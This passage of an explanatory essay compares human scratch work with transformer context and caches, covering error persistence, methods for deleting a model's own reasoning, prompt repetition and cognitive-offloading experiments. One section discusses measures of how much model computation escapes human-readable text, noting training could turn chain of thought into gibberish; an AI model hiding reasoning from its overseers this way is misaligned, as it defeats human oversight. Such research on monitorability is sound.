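Results were mixed when a model found the error itself. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than they had without the draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal score. The analysis included only runs in which the model had correctly rejected the draft, which should make the results, including GPT-OSS-20B's low score, look better than they are.

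These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning models ignored errors in the running total. Looking up a number and adding it is easy, so a reasoning model can redo the step whatever the history contains. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models solved only some of the time, and took the incorrect drafts from those models. A plausible wrong solution to a hard problem is probably more likely to mislead a model than a wrong total is.

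Most of the drafts also came from other models, so the main experiment doesn't directly measure how a mistake in a model's own scratchpad affects it. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own previous answer too, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved accuracy.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for seven open models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the context contained wrong answers and the model also answered wrongly, it repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time. This also happened with mistakes that the model had been unlikely to make by itself, so its existing tendencies do not fully explain the repetition. The models became more confident after seeing earlier answers, whether or not these were correct.

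A later statement can also override a correct calculation directly above it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model with three billion parameters solved school word problems. The researchers took 147 of its correct solutions, kept the steps, and put a wrong number in the final answer line. When the model read these altered solutions, it gave that wrong number 69% of the time.

### Letting a model discard its own work

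If labels and later corrections don't fully undo an error's effect, an obvious remedy is to delete the error. PENCIL's training texts marked exactly what to delete, but ordinary reasoning has no such marks. Three methods from 2026 try to work without them.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Free()*, added a cleaning mode to existing reasoning models. After every 5,000 tokens, the model pauses its reasoning and the software switches on a small set of extra parameters. The model then quotes the beginning and end of each passage to remove, so it can delete a long passage with a few tokens. A program cuts out the passages, recomputes the stored vectors for the text after the first cut, and switches off the extra parameters. They call the combined system Free()LM, after the programming command that releases memory.

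To create training examples, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggest deletions in 1,000 reasoning traces. They continued each trace eight times with the deletion and eight times without it. They kept a suggestion only if accuracy with the deletion was at least as high as without it, which left 6,648 of about 8,000 examples.

This filter seems to have mattered, because Gemini sometimes deleted work the reasoning model still needed, such as the coordinates for a geometry problem, and the model then generated the same passage again. Prompting Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, to choose its own deletions without training it to do so lowered its average score from 69.2% to 67.5%, while the trained version of Free()LM raised it to 70.5%.

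In *Neural Garbage Collection*, Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026) delete entries from the key-value cache without changing the text. In their arithmetic experiments, the model pauses every 256 tokens and discards half of its cache entries. It scores each entry by how much attention it receives from the five latest tokens, averages the scores over blocks of 32 neighbouring entries, and keeps the highest-scoring blocks. The cache size just before each deletion rises from 256 entries to 384, 448 and 480, then levels off at about 512 however long the text becomes.

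Each layer makes its own choice, so one layer may have lost 272 while another still has it. Nothing on paper corresponds to this.

A single reward for correct final answers trained the model both to reason and to choose which entries to delete. The task was Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 with a different target for each problem. To test whether the choice of entries mattered, Li and colleagues also trained a version that had to work with deletions but received no training signal for choosing them. It solved 35.7% of the problems, compared with 49.6% for the full method.

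In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a model to separate its attempts from their outcomes. They split a million reasoning traces wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggested a new step, and a larger model wrote a short conclusion for each step. After training on these texts, the model writes an attempt, states its outcome, and continues, while the software removes the attempt from the context and the cache. For 47 × 6, the attempt would contain the mistaken 272 and its correction, and the outcome would be 282.

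The table gives the results the researchers report, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Method | What it removes | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free()LM, Zheng and colleagues | Text and cache entries | From 44.2% to 48.1% on six benchmarks (8B model) | Cache down from 6.14 to 3.34 GB (235B model) |
| Neural Garbage Collection, Li and colleagues | Cache entries only | 49.6% on Countdown, against 21.2% for the best fixed rule (1.5B model) | Largest cache 2.4 times smaller |
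| Structured Thoughts, Sarwar and colleagues | Text and cache entries of each attempt | From 73.6% to 67.2% on seven benchmarks (8B model) | About 85% less context |

Of the three methods, only Free()LM did better than the same model with everything kept. It is also the only one that can keep a whole passage when nothing in it is superfluous. Neural Garbage Collection always discards a fixed share, though on competition mathematics it came close to a model with a full cache when it shrank the cache two- to threefold.

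Structured Thoughts deletes every attempt, and accuracy fell most on hard problems. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, the model got 19 right with its attempts in the context and 14 without them. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that splitting at words like "Wait" sometimes cuts a step in half, and that a summary may miss the step's real conclusion. These problems do little harm while the attempts remain in the context, but once the software deletes them, the model can't recover what the summary left out.

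Free()LM deletes repetition and digressions as well as mistakes, and long contexts cause other problems, so its gain doesn't show that old errors were to blame. In 480 runs of Qwen3-8B without deletion, 31 reached the context limit, and 26 of those had got stuck repeating themselves. On problems where Qwen3-235B generated more than 80,000 tokens and got none right, Free()LM raised accuracy to about 50% according to the abstract and 28% according to the conclusion. There were few such problems. Deletion also made the large model 56% slower per problem, partly because the software had to recompute vectors after each cut.

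Removing a token doesn't always remove its influence. In Structured Thoughts, the model computes the vectors for an outcome while the attempt is still in the context, and the software keeps those vectors after deleting the attempt, so information from it can still affect later steps. The entries that Neural Garbage Collection keeps can also contain information from deleted ones. Free()LM avoids this by recomputing the vectors. But in pilot experiments, Zheng and colleagues found almost no difference in performance when they kept the old vectors, so the leftover information may not matter much for accuracy.

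### Being able to edit and knowing what to edit

Some language models can change any word at any time, like a person with a pencil and an eraser, but they may not use this ability to correct mistakes.

In *Sumi 墨*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model with seven billion parameters that can revise its text in this way. Unlike a standard masked diffusion model, Sumi starts from random tokens and can replace any of them in any round. After Sumi finished an answer, the researchers gave it up to seven more passes to revise it.

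The model overwrote at least one token in 58% to 100% of its revision steps, depending on the task. Yet at most 1% of the tokens in the final text differed from the first version, because the model usually replaced a token and then put the original back. Only one of the 120 answers changed, and accuracy stayed the same on every task.

Sumi had many errors to correct. On the full benchmarks, it solved 33% of the school word problems and, in one of its two coding tests, 23% of the programming problems. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to improve an answer once it has settled on one. They used only 30 questions per task, describe the results as exploratory, and leave open whether revision aimed at likely errors would work better.

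Diab (2026) measured more directly which errors a model deletes, using Reviser, a small transformer that writes by generating actions: insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to the left of the cursor, or stop. A separate program carries out these actions on a page. To replace 272 with 282, the model would generate "insert 272, delete, insert 282", and the page would show only 282.

Reviser's readers see an erasable page, but the model itself reads only an append-only list of its own actions, which still contains "insert 272". After many moves, it has to infer from this list what the page looks like, which is the kind of task that Yang, Zhou and colleagues proved can be hard for left-to-right transformers.

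Reviser's training data contained about one deliberate mistake for every 20 tokens. Each mistake was a word taken from nearby in the same text, which was then deleted and replaced with the right word. To test what the model had learned, Diab inserted a mistake as if the model had just typed it and measured the probability that the next action would be to delete it.

| Token just typed | Probability of deleting it |
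|---|---|
| Repeat of the word before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| Word from nearby in the text, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| Random word | 0.14–0.19 |
| Plausible but wrong word | 0.05 |
| Correct word | 0.04 |

Reviser was thus barely more likely to delete a plausible wrong word than a correct one. Most of the mistakes it was trained on were easy to spot, but another version, which Diab trained on plausible mistakes produced by the language model GPT-2, learned little about deleting at all. Its probability of deleting was 0.10 for a repeated word and 0.05 for a correct one.

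The wrong 272 was also a plausible mistake, since it has the right number of digits and the right last digit. An eraser would not have helped the person notice the mistake or work out the correct value.

Human writers may also move around a text less than the comparison with an erasable page suggests. Diab trained two further versions of Reviser on writing orders fitted to keystroke records from CoAuthor, a dataset of people writing with suggestions from a language model. These versions moved the cursor between one and three times per hundred tokens, compared with about 20 times for a version trained on an artificial order. The figures describe models fitted to human typing and leave out deletions. They also concern prose on a screen, so they don't measure how often people revise a calculation on paper.

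### Reasons to keep errors visible

Someone playing the Game of 24 on paper who erases a failed combination may try it again ten minutes later. If she had crossed it out instead, she could see that it had already failed. The Nemotron models that did better after recognising a faulty draft may likewise have benefited from having the failed attempt in their context.

However, such a warning doesn't always help a model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models working as agents, which issue commands to other software. After a command failed, the models became more likely to issue it again. When it failed twice, the effect grew by 3.33 nats (a logarithmic unit), or a factor of about 28. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, and telling the models not to repeat the command slightly increased repetition.

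The paper's explanation is that a prohibition has to name the command, and each additional copy of the command in the context makes the model more likely to produce it. A useful record of failures might therefore describe what went wrong without quoting the failed command.

Training can also affect how a model handles its mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts models partway through incorrect solutions and rewards them for reaching the right answer, to make them better at recovering from early mistakes. A model can only practise this if the mistakes remain in its context.

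Visible errors also help people who check the work. A teacher can see from the crossed-out 272 that the pupil made a mistake with the carry and then noticed it. If the pupil had erased it, the page would look the same as one by somebody who got 282 straight away. People can still miss visible mistakes, though, and one bug persisted through a relay of 41 people.

Software can remove a passage from the model's context but save it for a person to inspect. Neural Garbage Collection deletes only cache entries, so the full text remains, but a reader can't tell from it which parts the model could still use when it wrote each line.

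## Rereading a page and attending to a cache

The crossed-out 272 helps the person only if she looks at it again. She can't take in the whole page at once, so she has to decide where to look and when. A transformer can attend to its entire context at every step, but it uses vectors it computed when it first processed each token.

### Looking again instead of remembering

In 1995 the psychologists Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz studied how people divide a task between their eyes and their memory. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* reports that participants used a computer screen with three areas: a model made of coloured blocks, a supply of loose blocks, and a workspace where they had to rebuild the model as quickly and accurately as possible. Each model had eight blocks, according to Luo and Franchak (2022).

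Participants commonly looked at the same block in the model twice, once before picking up a matching block and once before putting it down. The first look probably gave them the colour and the second the position. Eight blocks are too many to remember at once, but participants could have memorised two or three at a time and placed them without looking back.

Pelz, in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, concludes that using working memory takes more effort than moving the eyes. He notes that the participants could easily have memorised groups of several blocks. In his view, people use both memory and repeated looks, and the balance depends on how much effort each takes.

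Earlier studies consistently found that people relied more on memory when they had to wait for information to appear, according to *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024). A page on the desk is always available, so people tend to look things up even when they could have remembered them.

A second look can also give a different result from the first. When the person wrote 272, she took it to be 47 × 6. Once she has thought of 50 × 6 = 300, she looks at 272 again and sees that it is too small. She is rereading the same digits from scratch, with everything she has worked out since.

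### What the cache holds

In each layer of a transformer, the network computes three new vectors from every token's current vector. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value holds the content that other tokens can retrieve. To process a new token, an attention head compares its query q with the key kⱼ of every token so far, including the new one. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values vⱼ:

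wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Attention for later tokens uses the keys and values of earlier tokens but never their queries, so the key-value cache stores only a set of keys and a set of values for each token in each layer.

The cache holds a lot of data. In a model with 32 layers, where a token's keys and values each take up 4,096 16-bit numbers per layer, every token adds 32 × 2 × 4,096 numbers to the cache, or about half a megabyte. Many models save space by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values. In Mistral-7B, one of the models that Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) examined in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, four heads share each set, so the cache is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be.

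The cache can include results that were never written down, whereas a sheet of paper holds only what the person wrote on it. For instance, by the time the model has processed "47 × 6 =", some layer may have computed the carry of 4 from 7 × 6. If so, later tokens can retrieve that carry through attention.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) discusses how Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that translates internal vectors into words, to follow how a model processes ambiguous words such as "bank". In the shallow layers, the vector for "bank" mixed the word's two meanings. By the deeper layers, the model had used the surrounding text to select the river bank meaning. Later tokens can retrieve that choice, even though the written word is only "bank".

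### Entries that stay the same

Because attention runs only backwards, adding a new token to the cache leaves all the older entries as they were.

Suppose a text mentions a fishing pole, then a bank, and two sentences later a queue of customers. A person who rereads "bank" will now take it to mean a financial bank, but the model's cached entries for the word still represent a riverbank. As with the 272, the model can correct this only in the vectors of later tokens.

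The old entry has another limitation. In the diagram Mozer and colleagues use, the model settles on the river meaning of "bank" in the sixth layer. Layers 1 to 5 therefore can't use that meaning when they process later tokens, and may fall back on the common association between banks and money.

Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with an exchange from 2025. They told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked what he should wear on his feet. The model gave advice for a river bank. When they asked whether he would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely.

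They note that newer models are much less prone to this error. The example is also weak evidence because the model's first answer contained the words "river bank", so the correct meaning was already in the text, where every layer could use it. Lepori and colleagues provide better evidence. Their measurements showed that errors followed when the model had to respond before its vectors had converged on a meaning.

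### Giving the model the text twice

Since the vectors for a word can't change, one remedy is to process the word again. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models each prompt twice in a row. Tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first, so the model processes the beginning of the text with the end already in its context.

They tested seven models popular in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and asked them to answer without reasoning first. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce about seven significant results in 70 tests, and roughly half of those would be drops in accuracy.

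The pattern of the gains fits the explanation. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question. Without repetition, the model had to process the options before seeing the question.

The most striking result came from a task designed to show the effect, in which the model read a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, answered correctly 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. The model processes the first copy of the list before it reaches the question, but the question is already in its context when it processes the second.

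To check that the longer input wasn't responsible, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt to the same length with full stops. The padding didn't help, much as rows of dots hadn't helped in earlier experiments by Wei and colleagues.

Repeating only part of a prompt may not help. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating just the question neither improved nor reduced performance on three question-answering datasets. If the question follows a passage, a second copy of the question leaves the passage's vectors unchanged, which could explain why repeating the question alone didn't help.

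Repetition also made little difference when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, with five significant gains and one loss in 28 tests. They point out that a chain of thought often begins by repeating parts of the question anyway, and that reasoning models often learn to do this from reward training. Xu and colleagues had reported in 2023 that telling a model to read the question again improved its reasoning.

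A person can reread a line by moving her eyes, without changing the page. To reread a line by processing it again, a transformer needs another copy of it in the context. A copy in the prompt adds little time, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. If the model must generate the copy itself, it needs a separate pass for every token.

### The way back to the bottom layer

The model computes new vectors for the second copy of a prompt, but it again starts from the tokens at the bottom layer. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through a sampled token.

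In the 32-layer model, the top layer's final vector might have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so writing out the whole vector would take about 4,200 tokens.

Less information is lost than this comparison suggests, because most of what the model worked out for a token is still available through the 4.2 million bits that the token added to the cache. But each layer can read only its own part of the cache, and what it retrieves goes only to the layers above. If layer 20 finishes an intermediate result, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 onwards. So the sampled token limits the number of consecutive steps much more than the total amount of information that passes between tokens.

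Suppose the model has to track something that changes with every token, such as the position of a piece on a board. Mozer and colleagues write the task as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where the new state sₜ depends on the old state and the latest input xₜ. If each update takes one layer, the first result is ready after layer 1 and the 32nd after layer 32. A 32-layer model then has no layer left for the next update. A larger cache wouldn't help, because it doesn't add layers.

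Some tasks take fewer steps when a network does parts of them in parallel. To add 3, 5, 2 and 7, it can work out 3 + 5 and 2 + 7 at the same time and then add 8 and 9, which takes two steps instead of three. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that, for inputs of length n, log n layers are necessary and sufficient to follow any finite-state machine. The proof doesn't show that a model can learn such solutions.

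Writing the state as text avoids the problem because each written result re-enters the model at the bottom layer. 15.6 bits per token is plenty for a short number or a name.

Mozer and colleagues regard this as a poor solution for ordinary understanding, because people automatically work out which kind of bank a sentence means, without thinking it through in words. They prefer recurrent networks, in which results from deep layers can return to shallow ones without passing through text.

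### Notes in the middle of the text

A scratchpad normally comes after the question, so it can't affect the vectors the model has already computed for the input. In the 2023 paper *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues let the model write notes partway through the input.

The model reads the input one token at a time. Whenever its most probable next token starts a note, it writes the note and then goes on reading. For example, after reading "Alice has the box" and "Alice is at the park", it might write "The box is at the park". When it then reads "The key is in the box", the note is already in the context, and the model can use it to conclude that the key is at the park too.

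Lanchantin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer directly, to use a scratchpad after the question, or to write notes within the input. The table shows accuracy on four tasks, in per cent. The test problems were longer or harder than the training problems in every row but the second.

| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad | Notes within the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that need four linked facts | 37.4 | 94.2 | 97.8 |
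| Programs with 2–100 statements | 44.6 | 72.2 | 95.5 |
| Programs with 101–200 statements | 24.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 |
| Chains of 9–19 true-or-false assignments | 71.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 |
| Naming a chess piece late in a long game | 82.9 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

The large differences on the programs are partly due to GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens. The scratchpad version had to copy out the whole program to show where each value changed, and often ran out of room before it could answer. Where space wasn't a problem, as in the stories and the true-or-false task, notes within the input had only a small advantage over a scratchpad. The researchers suggest that, in the stories, it helps to write an inference close to the facts it depends on.

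The training texts contained correct notes in the right places, so the model didn't have to discover for itself what was worth writing down.

### Finding an entry in a long record

A person takes longer to find a figure in a thick notebook than on a single page, but once she finds it, she can read it just as well. Attention searches all the entries in the cache at once and returns a weighted average, so enough irrelevant entries can together outweigh the right one.

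Under the formula for the weights, if the right entry scores 10 points higher than each of the others, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of any one of them. Its share of the total weight still depends on how many other entries there are.

| Entries in the context | Share of attention on the right entry |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

For the share of attention to stay the same, the difference in scores has to grow with the logarithm of the length. These percentages show why a retrieval mechanism that works on a short text can fail on a long one. They don't predict a trained model's accuracy, because the model can learn larger differences and has many attention heads.

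Measured accuracy also falls with length, as in the running totals that Sinha and colleagues tested. When GPT-2 answered directly, its accuracy on the programs fell from 44.6% to 24.4% as the programs got longer. Both tasks involve calculation, so neither measures retrieval alone. Flash-Lite's score of 21.33% on the 50 names shows that retrieval can be hard even in a short text, depending on whether the question comes before the list.

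### Measuring the steps that leave no text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated Gemma 3's step counts for a single forward pass because they treat every generated token as something people can read.

The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A point in the computation counts if it meets three conditions:

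- The model started from training that taught it to produce human-readable material at that point.
- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has since modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

With this rule, the depth of a standard transformer is roughly

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the vectors, S the length of the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. With a context of just one token, it would be 2,080. The enormous cache of a long context therefore adds only about a quarter to the number of consecutive steps.

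Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with an ordinary chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000. If a model instead feeds its final vector back to the bottom layer, the depths of the passes add up. A hundred such steps would give the 32-layer model a depth of 262,400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if the model can also save vectors in a permanent memory and work on them again later, the number of layers and the length of the text no longer limit its depth.

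*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of feedback. The researchers gave a model texts that all ended in a colon but differed in some earlier fact, then tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could recover the fact from the bottom layer's input at the colon. In the ordinary set-up, the probe did little better than chance, because the model represents every colon by the same vector at that point. When the model combined this vector with the top-layer result from the previous token, the probe's accuracy rose to 99.6% on one task and 100% on another. The paper cautions that this shows the information is present at the bottom layer, but not that the model uses it.

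Diffusion models are harder to classify because they revise a whole block of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that one such model from Google has a depth of at most 23,571 if the drafts between rounds count as readable. That is about 1.1 times the figure for a comparable Gemma 4 model. If the drafts don't count as readable, the depth is roughly multiplied by the number of rounds, which is usually 12 to 16 but can reach 48.

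These figures measure how many steps an architecture allows, and a model may use far fewer. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their definition, because the extra steps involve very little computation. A low depth also doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model's chain of thought, since the measure stays the same if training turns it into gibberish.

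### Stopping and resuming

Suppose the computer crashes and loses the cache just after the model has written "47 × 6 = 282". If the software has saved the tokens, it can run them through the model again and rebuild every key and value.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to someone solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They note that a scratchpad supplements a person's memory, whereas the tokens are the only thing that persists from one cycle of a language model to the next.

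An ordinary transformer meets Turing's condition by construction, because it can stop after any token and a copy with the same weights can continue from there. The weights correspond to what Turing's worker knows about how to follow the notes.

Strictly speaking, the software must save the tokens, not just the characters. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) explains that the text on the screen is only a rendering of the token sequence, and that different sequences can produce the same text. For example, "282" might be a single token, or "28" followed by "2". If the software has deleted parts of the cache, it must also save a record of the deletions, or the restarted model will have access to more than the original did.

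Rounding can cause a restarted run to diverge as well. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Software that uses a cache adds numbers in a different order from software that recomputes everything, so the results can differ slightly.

Chodavarapu and Xu compared the two methods on school word problems with three small models. With 16-bit numbers, the methods produced different texts in every case, even when the program always picked the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, they produced the same tokens. A tiny numerical change affects the choice only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once the program picks a different token, everything after it can change.

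Uninterrupted runs have the same problem, so the crash adds no new kind of uncertainty. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a reasoning model can produce a different chain of thought when the type or number of processors changes, or when they handle a different number of requests together.

Because the tokens determine the cache, a model can't keep a secret the way a person can. A person can think of a number between 1 and 100 and remember it while somebody else guesses. Mozer and colleagues asked a fast version of Gemini 3 to do this and to reply only "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The model could have played consistently by choosing replies that fitted the earlier ones, but it had no stored number to check them against.

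A version of Gemini 3 that reasons before answering wrote the number 42 in its scratchpad. When the user guessed 42, it replied "lower". The model failed to use the number even though it was in its context.

By contrast, the person multiplying 47 by 86 remembers the next step but hasn't written it down. She must write a complete note before somebody else can take over.

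## Choosing what to write down

If nobody else has to take over the calculation, the person multiplying 47 by 86 can leave most of her thinking off the page, including the carry of 4 and her reason for doubting 272.

Writing is slow, so a step isn't worth writing down if someone working on paper can remember it for a few seconds or easily redo it. A short note can also remind her of much more than it records. If she wrote "carry?" next to 272, she might recall an hour later what she had suspected and how to check it, though the note could mean nothing to anyone else.

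Notes can help even if nobody reads them again. In *Listening and Note Taking* (1972), the psychologists Di Vesta and Gray distinguished two functions of notes. Notes store information for later, and they help the writer process the material as she writes, because she has to select what matters and put it in her own words. Writing 3760 under 282 does both, since it saves the number and lines up the digits for addition. The extra forward passes a transformer gets from its scratchpad are closer to the second function.

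### What people stop remembering

The blocks experiment from 1995 showed that people often look at a display again instead of memorising it. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) used a similar task to find out how this affects what people remember later.

In their first experiment, 172 students copied 20 arrangements of 12 everyday objects on a tablet. They could see the original or their copy, but not both at once. For half of the students, the original took two seconds to appear each time they opened it. Afterwards, all the students took an unannounced test in which they had to rebuild each arrangement from memory by choosing from 24 pictures.

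| Average per arrangement | Original appears at once | Original appears after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Times the student opened the original | 3.61 | 2.31 |
| Pictures copied correctly after the first look | 5.45 | 7.22 |
| Copying time, without the delays | 49 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Pictures later put in the right place, out of 12 | 5.91 | 7.07 |

The students with instant access worked faster and were no less accurate, but they remembered less. The analysis suggests that the students who had to wait two seconds remembered more mainly because they had copied more pictures from memory, though they could also have used the waits to rehearse.

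In a second experiment, with eight pictures per arrangement, the researchers told half the students about the memory test in advance. These students looked back less often and remembered more. With instant access, they later placed 5.17 pictures correctly, compared with 4.20 for students who didn't expect a test.

The third experiment shows that relying on a display doesn't have to harm memory this much. Some students had to look at the original again for each picture. Those who didn't expect a memory test placed 1.84 of the 12 pictures correctly, while those who did expect one placed 4.18. The second score was close to those of students who had copied as they liked (4.69 without a warning about the test and 5.18 with one). People who can look something up don't need to memorise it, but they still can if they have a reason to.

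These students relied on a display somebody else had made, but Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, studied lists that people typed themselves. In each of two experiments, 40 students typed words as they appeared on a screen. They could look at their first two lists during the memory test, so they got almost every word right. The third list had 48 words, six from each of eight categories, in random order. The researchers told half of the students beforehand that they would not have this list during the test, then withheld it from everyone.

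The students who had expected to keep their list recalled far fewer words. In both experiments, the gap was more than twice the typical spread of scores within a group. They also recognised only 68% of the words, compared with about 85% for the other students, and were about twice as likely to accept a word that hadn't been on the list. Both groups had typed every word, so writing something down doesn't guarantee processing it in the way Di Vesta and Gray described.

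The students who trusted their list also recalled words from fewer categories and were less likely to name words from the same category together. This matters for short notes because a cue such as "fruit" can bring back six words only if the person has already connected them. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that people kept such connections even when they expected to have their notes, but the lists in that study had only 10 to 15 words on a single theme, which makes the connection easy to notice.

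People can offload plans as well as facts. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) asked 320 students to decide whether strings of letters were real words. When certain words appeared, such as DUNE, the students had to press the space bar and type the word's partner, in this case MANOR. In the first session, some students had the word pairs on the screen as reminders and others did not. In the second session, the researchers promised reminders to one group, told another there was a 50% chance of them, and again gave the third group none.

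While waiting for the words to appear, students who had been certain of getting reminders reported thinking about the words in about 15% of spot checks, compared with about 40% for students without reminders. The researchers then withheld the promised reminders from some students, who responded correctly to only 15% of the words. Students who had never had reminders responded correctly to 29%, and those with a 50% chance of a reminder to 21%. Each session had only four such words, so individual scores are rough.

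People may need experience with a reminder before they stop keeping the plan in mind. In an earlier study by Dupre and colleagues, students who had just one session with reminders thought about the task as often as students who had none.

### What the notes rely on

A short note works only if the reader already knows a great deal. In *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995), Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that skilled people can keep track of far more than a handful of items because they store information in long-term memory as they work, and need to keep in mind only the cues for retrieving it.

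In one well-known example, a student practised repeating strings of digits for more than 200 hours and went from about seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

Notes on paper can cue steps that the writer already knows. Someone who has practised long multiplication reads "47 × 80" as an instruction to work out 47 × 8 and add a zero. Her memory also changes while she works. After calculating that 47 × 6 is 282, she may remember it the next time it comes up, and after fifty problems she will probably need to write fewer steps.

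A transformer's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can reuse what it works out during a task only while that is in its context, and once the software clears the context, the model starts the next task with the same knowledge as before. But writing down a number such as 282 doesn't make the model store anything else less well.

Practice can shorten a model's written work during training, when the weights change. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) follows language models through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, and describes four stages. The models first give wrong answers without reasoning, then write out reasoning but still fail, then reason successfully, and finally solve the tasks without writing any steps. The paper compares the reasoning tokens to human working memory.

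### Thinking without writing

The person can stare at 272 for a minute, think of 50 × 6, and write nothing. Without writing, an ordinary transformer can do only the work that fits into a single forward pass. To get another pass, it has to generate a token, even if only a dot.

The model also has no separate stage for deciding whether to record a step it has completed. After "47 × 6 =", it can continue with "282" or start spelling out that 7 × 6 is 42. Its training and the prompt determine which is more likely.

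Prompts alone can shorten the text a lot. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), Silei Xu and colleagues at the software company Zoom asked models to think step by step but to write at most five words per step. They included a few worked examples in this terse style. For 47 × 86, the result might look like this:

> 47×6=282; 47×80=3760; sum 4042

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 95% right with an ordinary chain of thought of roughly 200 tokens per answer, and about 91% right with roughly 40. Most of the words were therefore unnecessary for most of the problems, but shortening the text lowered accuracy somewhat.

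Without the worked examples, the terse style helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much less, raising its accuracy only a few percentage points above answering directly. The researchers suspect that such notes are rare in the models' training data. If so, a model may depend on how people usually write out their steps, even when a shorter version contains the same numbers.

Another way to shorten the text is to stop the model early. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes to predict a model's final answer from its vectors as it reasoned. The model often kept generating deliberation after its vectors already indicated the final answer, especially on easier tasks, though words such as "Wait" tended to appear when it was uncertain. When a probe assigns a high enough probability to one answer, the software can end the reasoning and avoid generating the remaining tokens.

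Changing the method can save more tokens than terse wording can. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a checkerboard logic puzzle that a person solved with a short argument about the layout of the colours. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens on the same puzzle, listing coordinates one by one and switching between hypotheses. This is a single example, but cutting words alone could not have turned those 7,000 tokens into the short argument, because the model would have needed the idea about the colours.

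### Comparing effort

Reasoning models write down much more than people do, but they tend to write more on the problems that take people longer. The main evidence is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the researchers gave people and models the same seven types of problem, timed the people's answers and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

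Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found an average correlation of 0.57 between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's response times within a type of problem (1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 none). Between types, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points.

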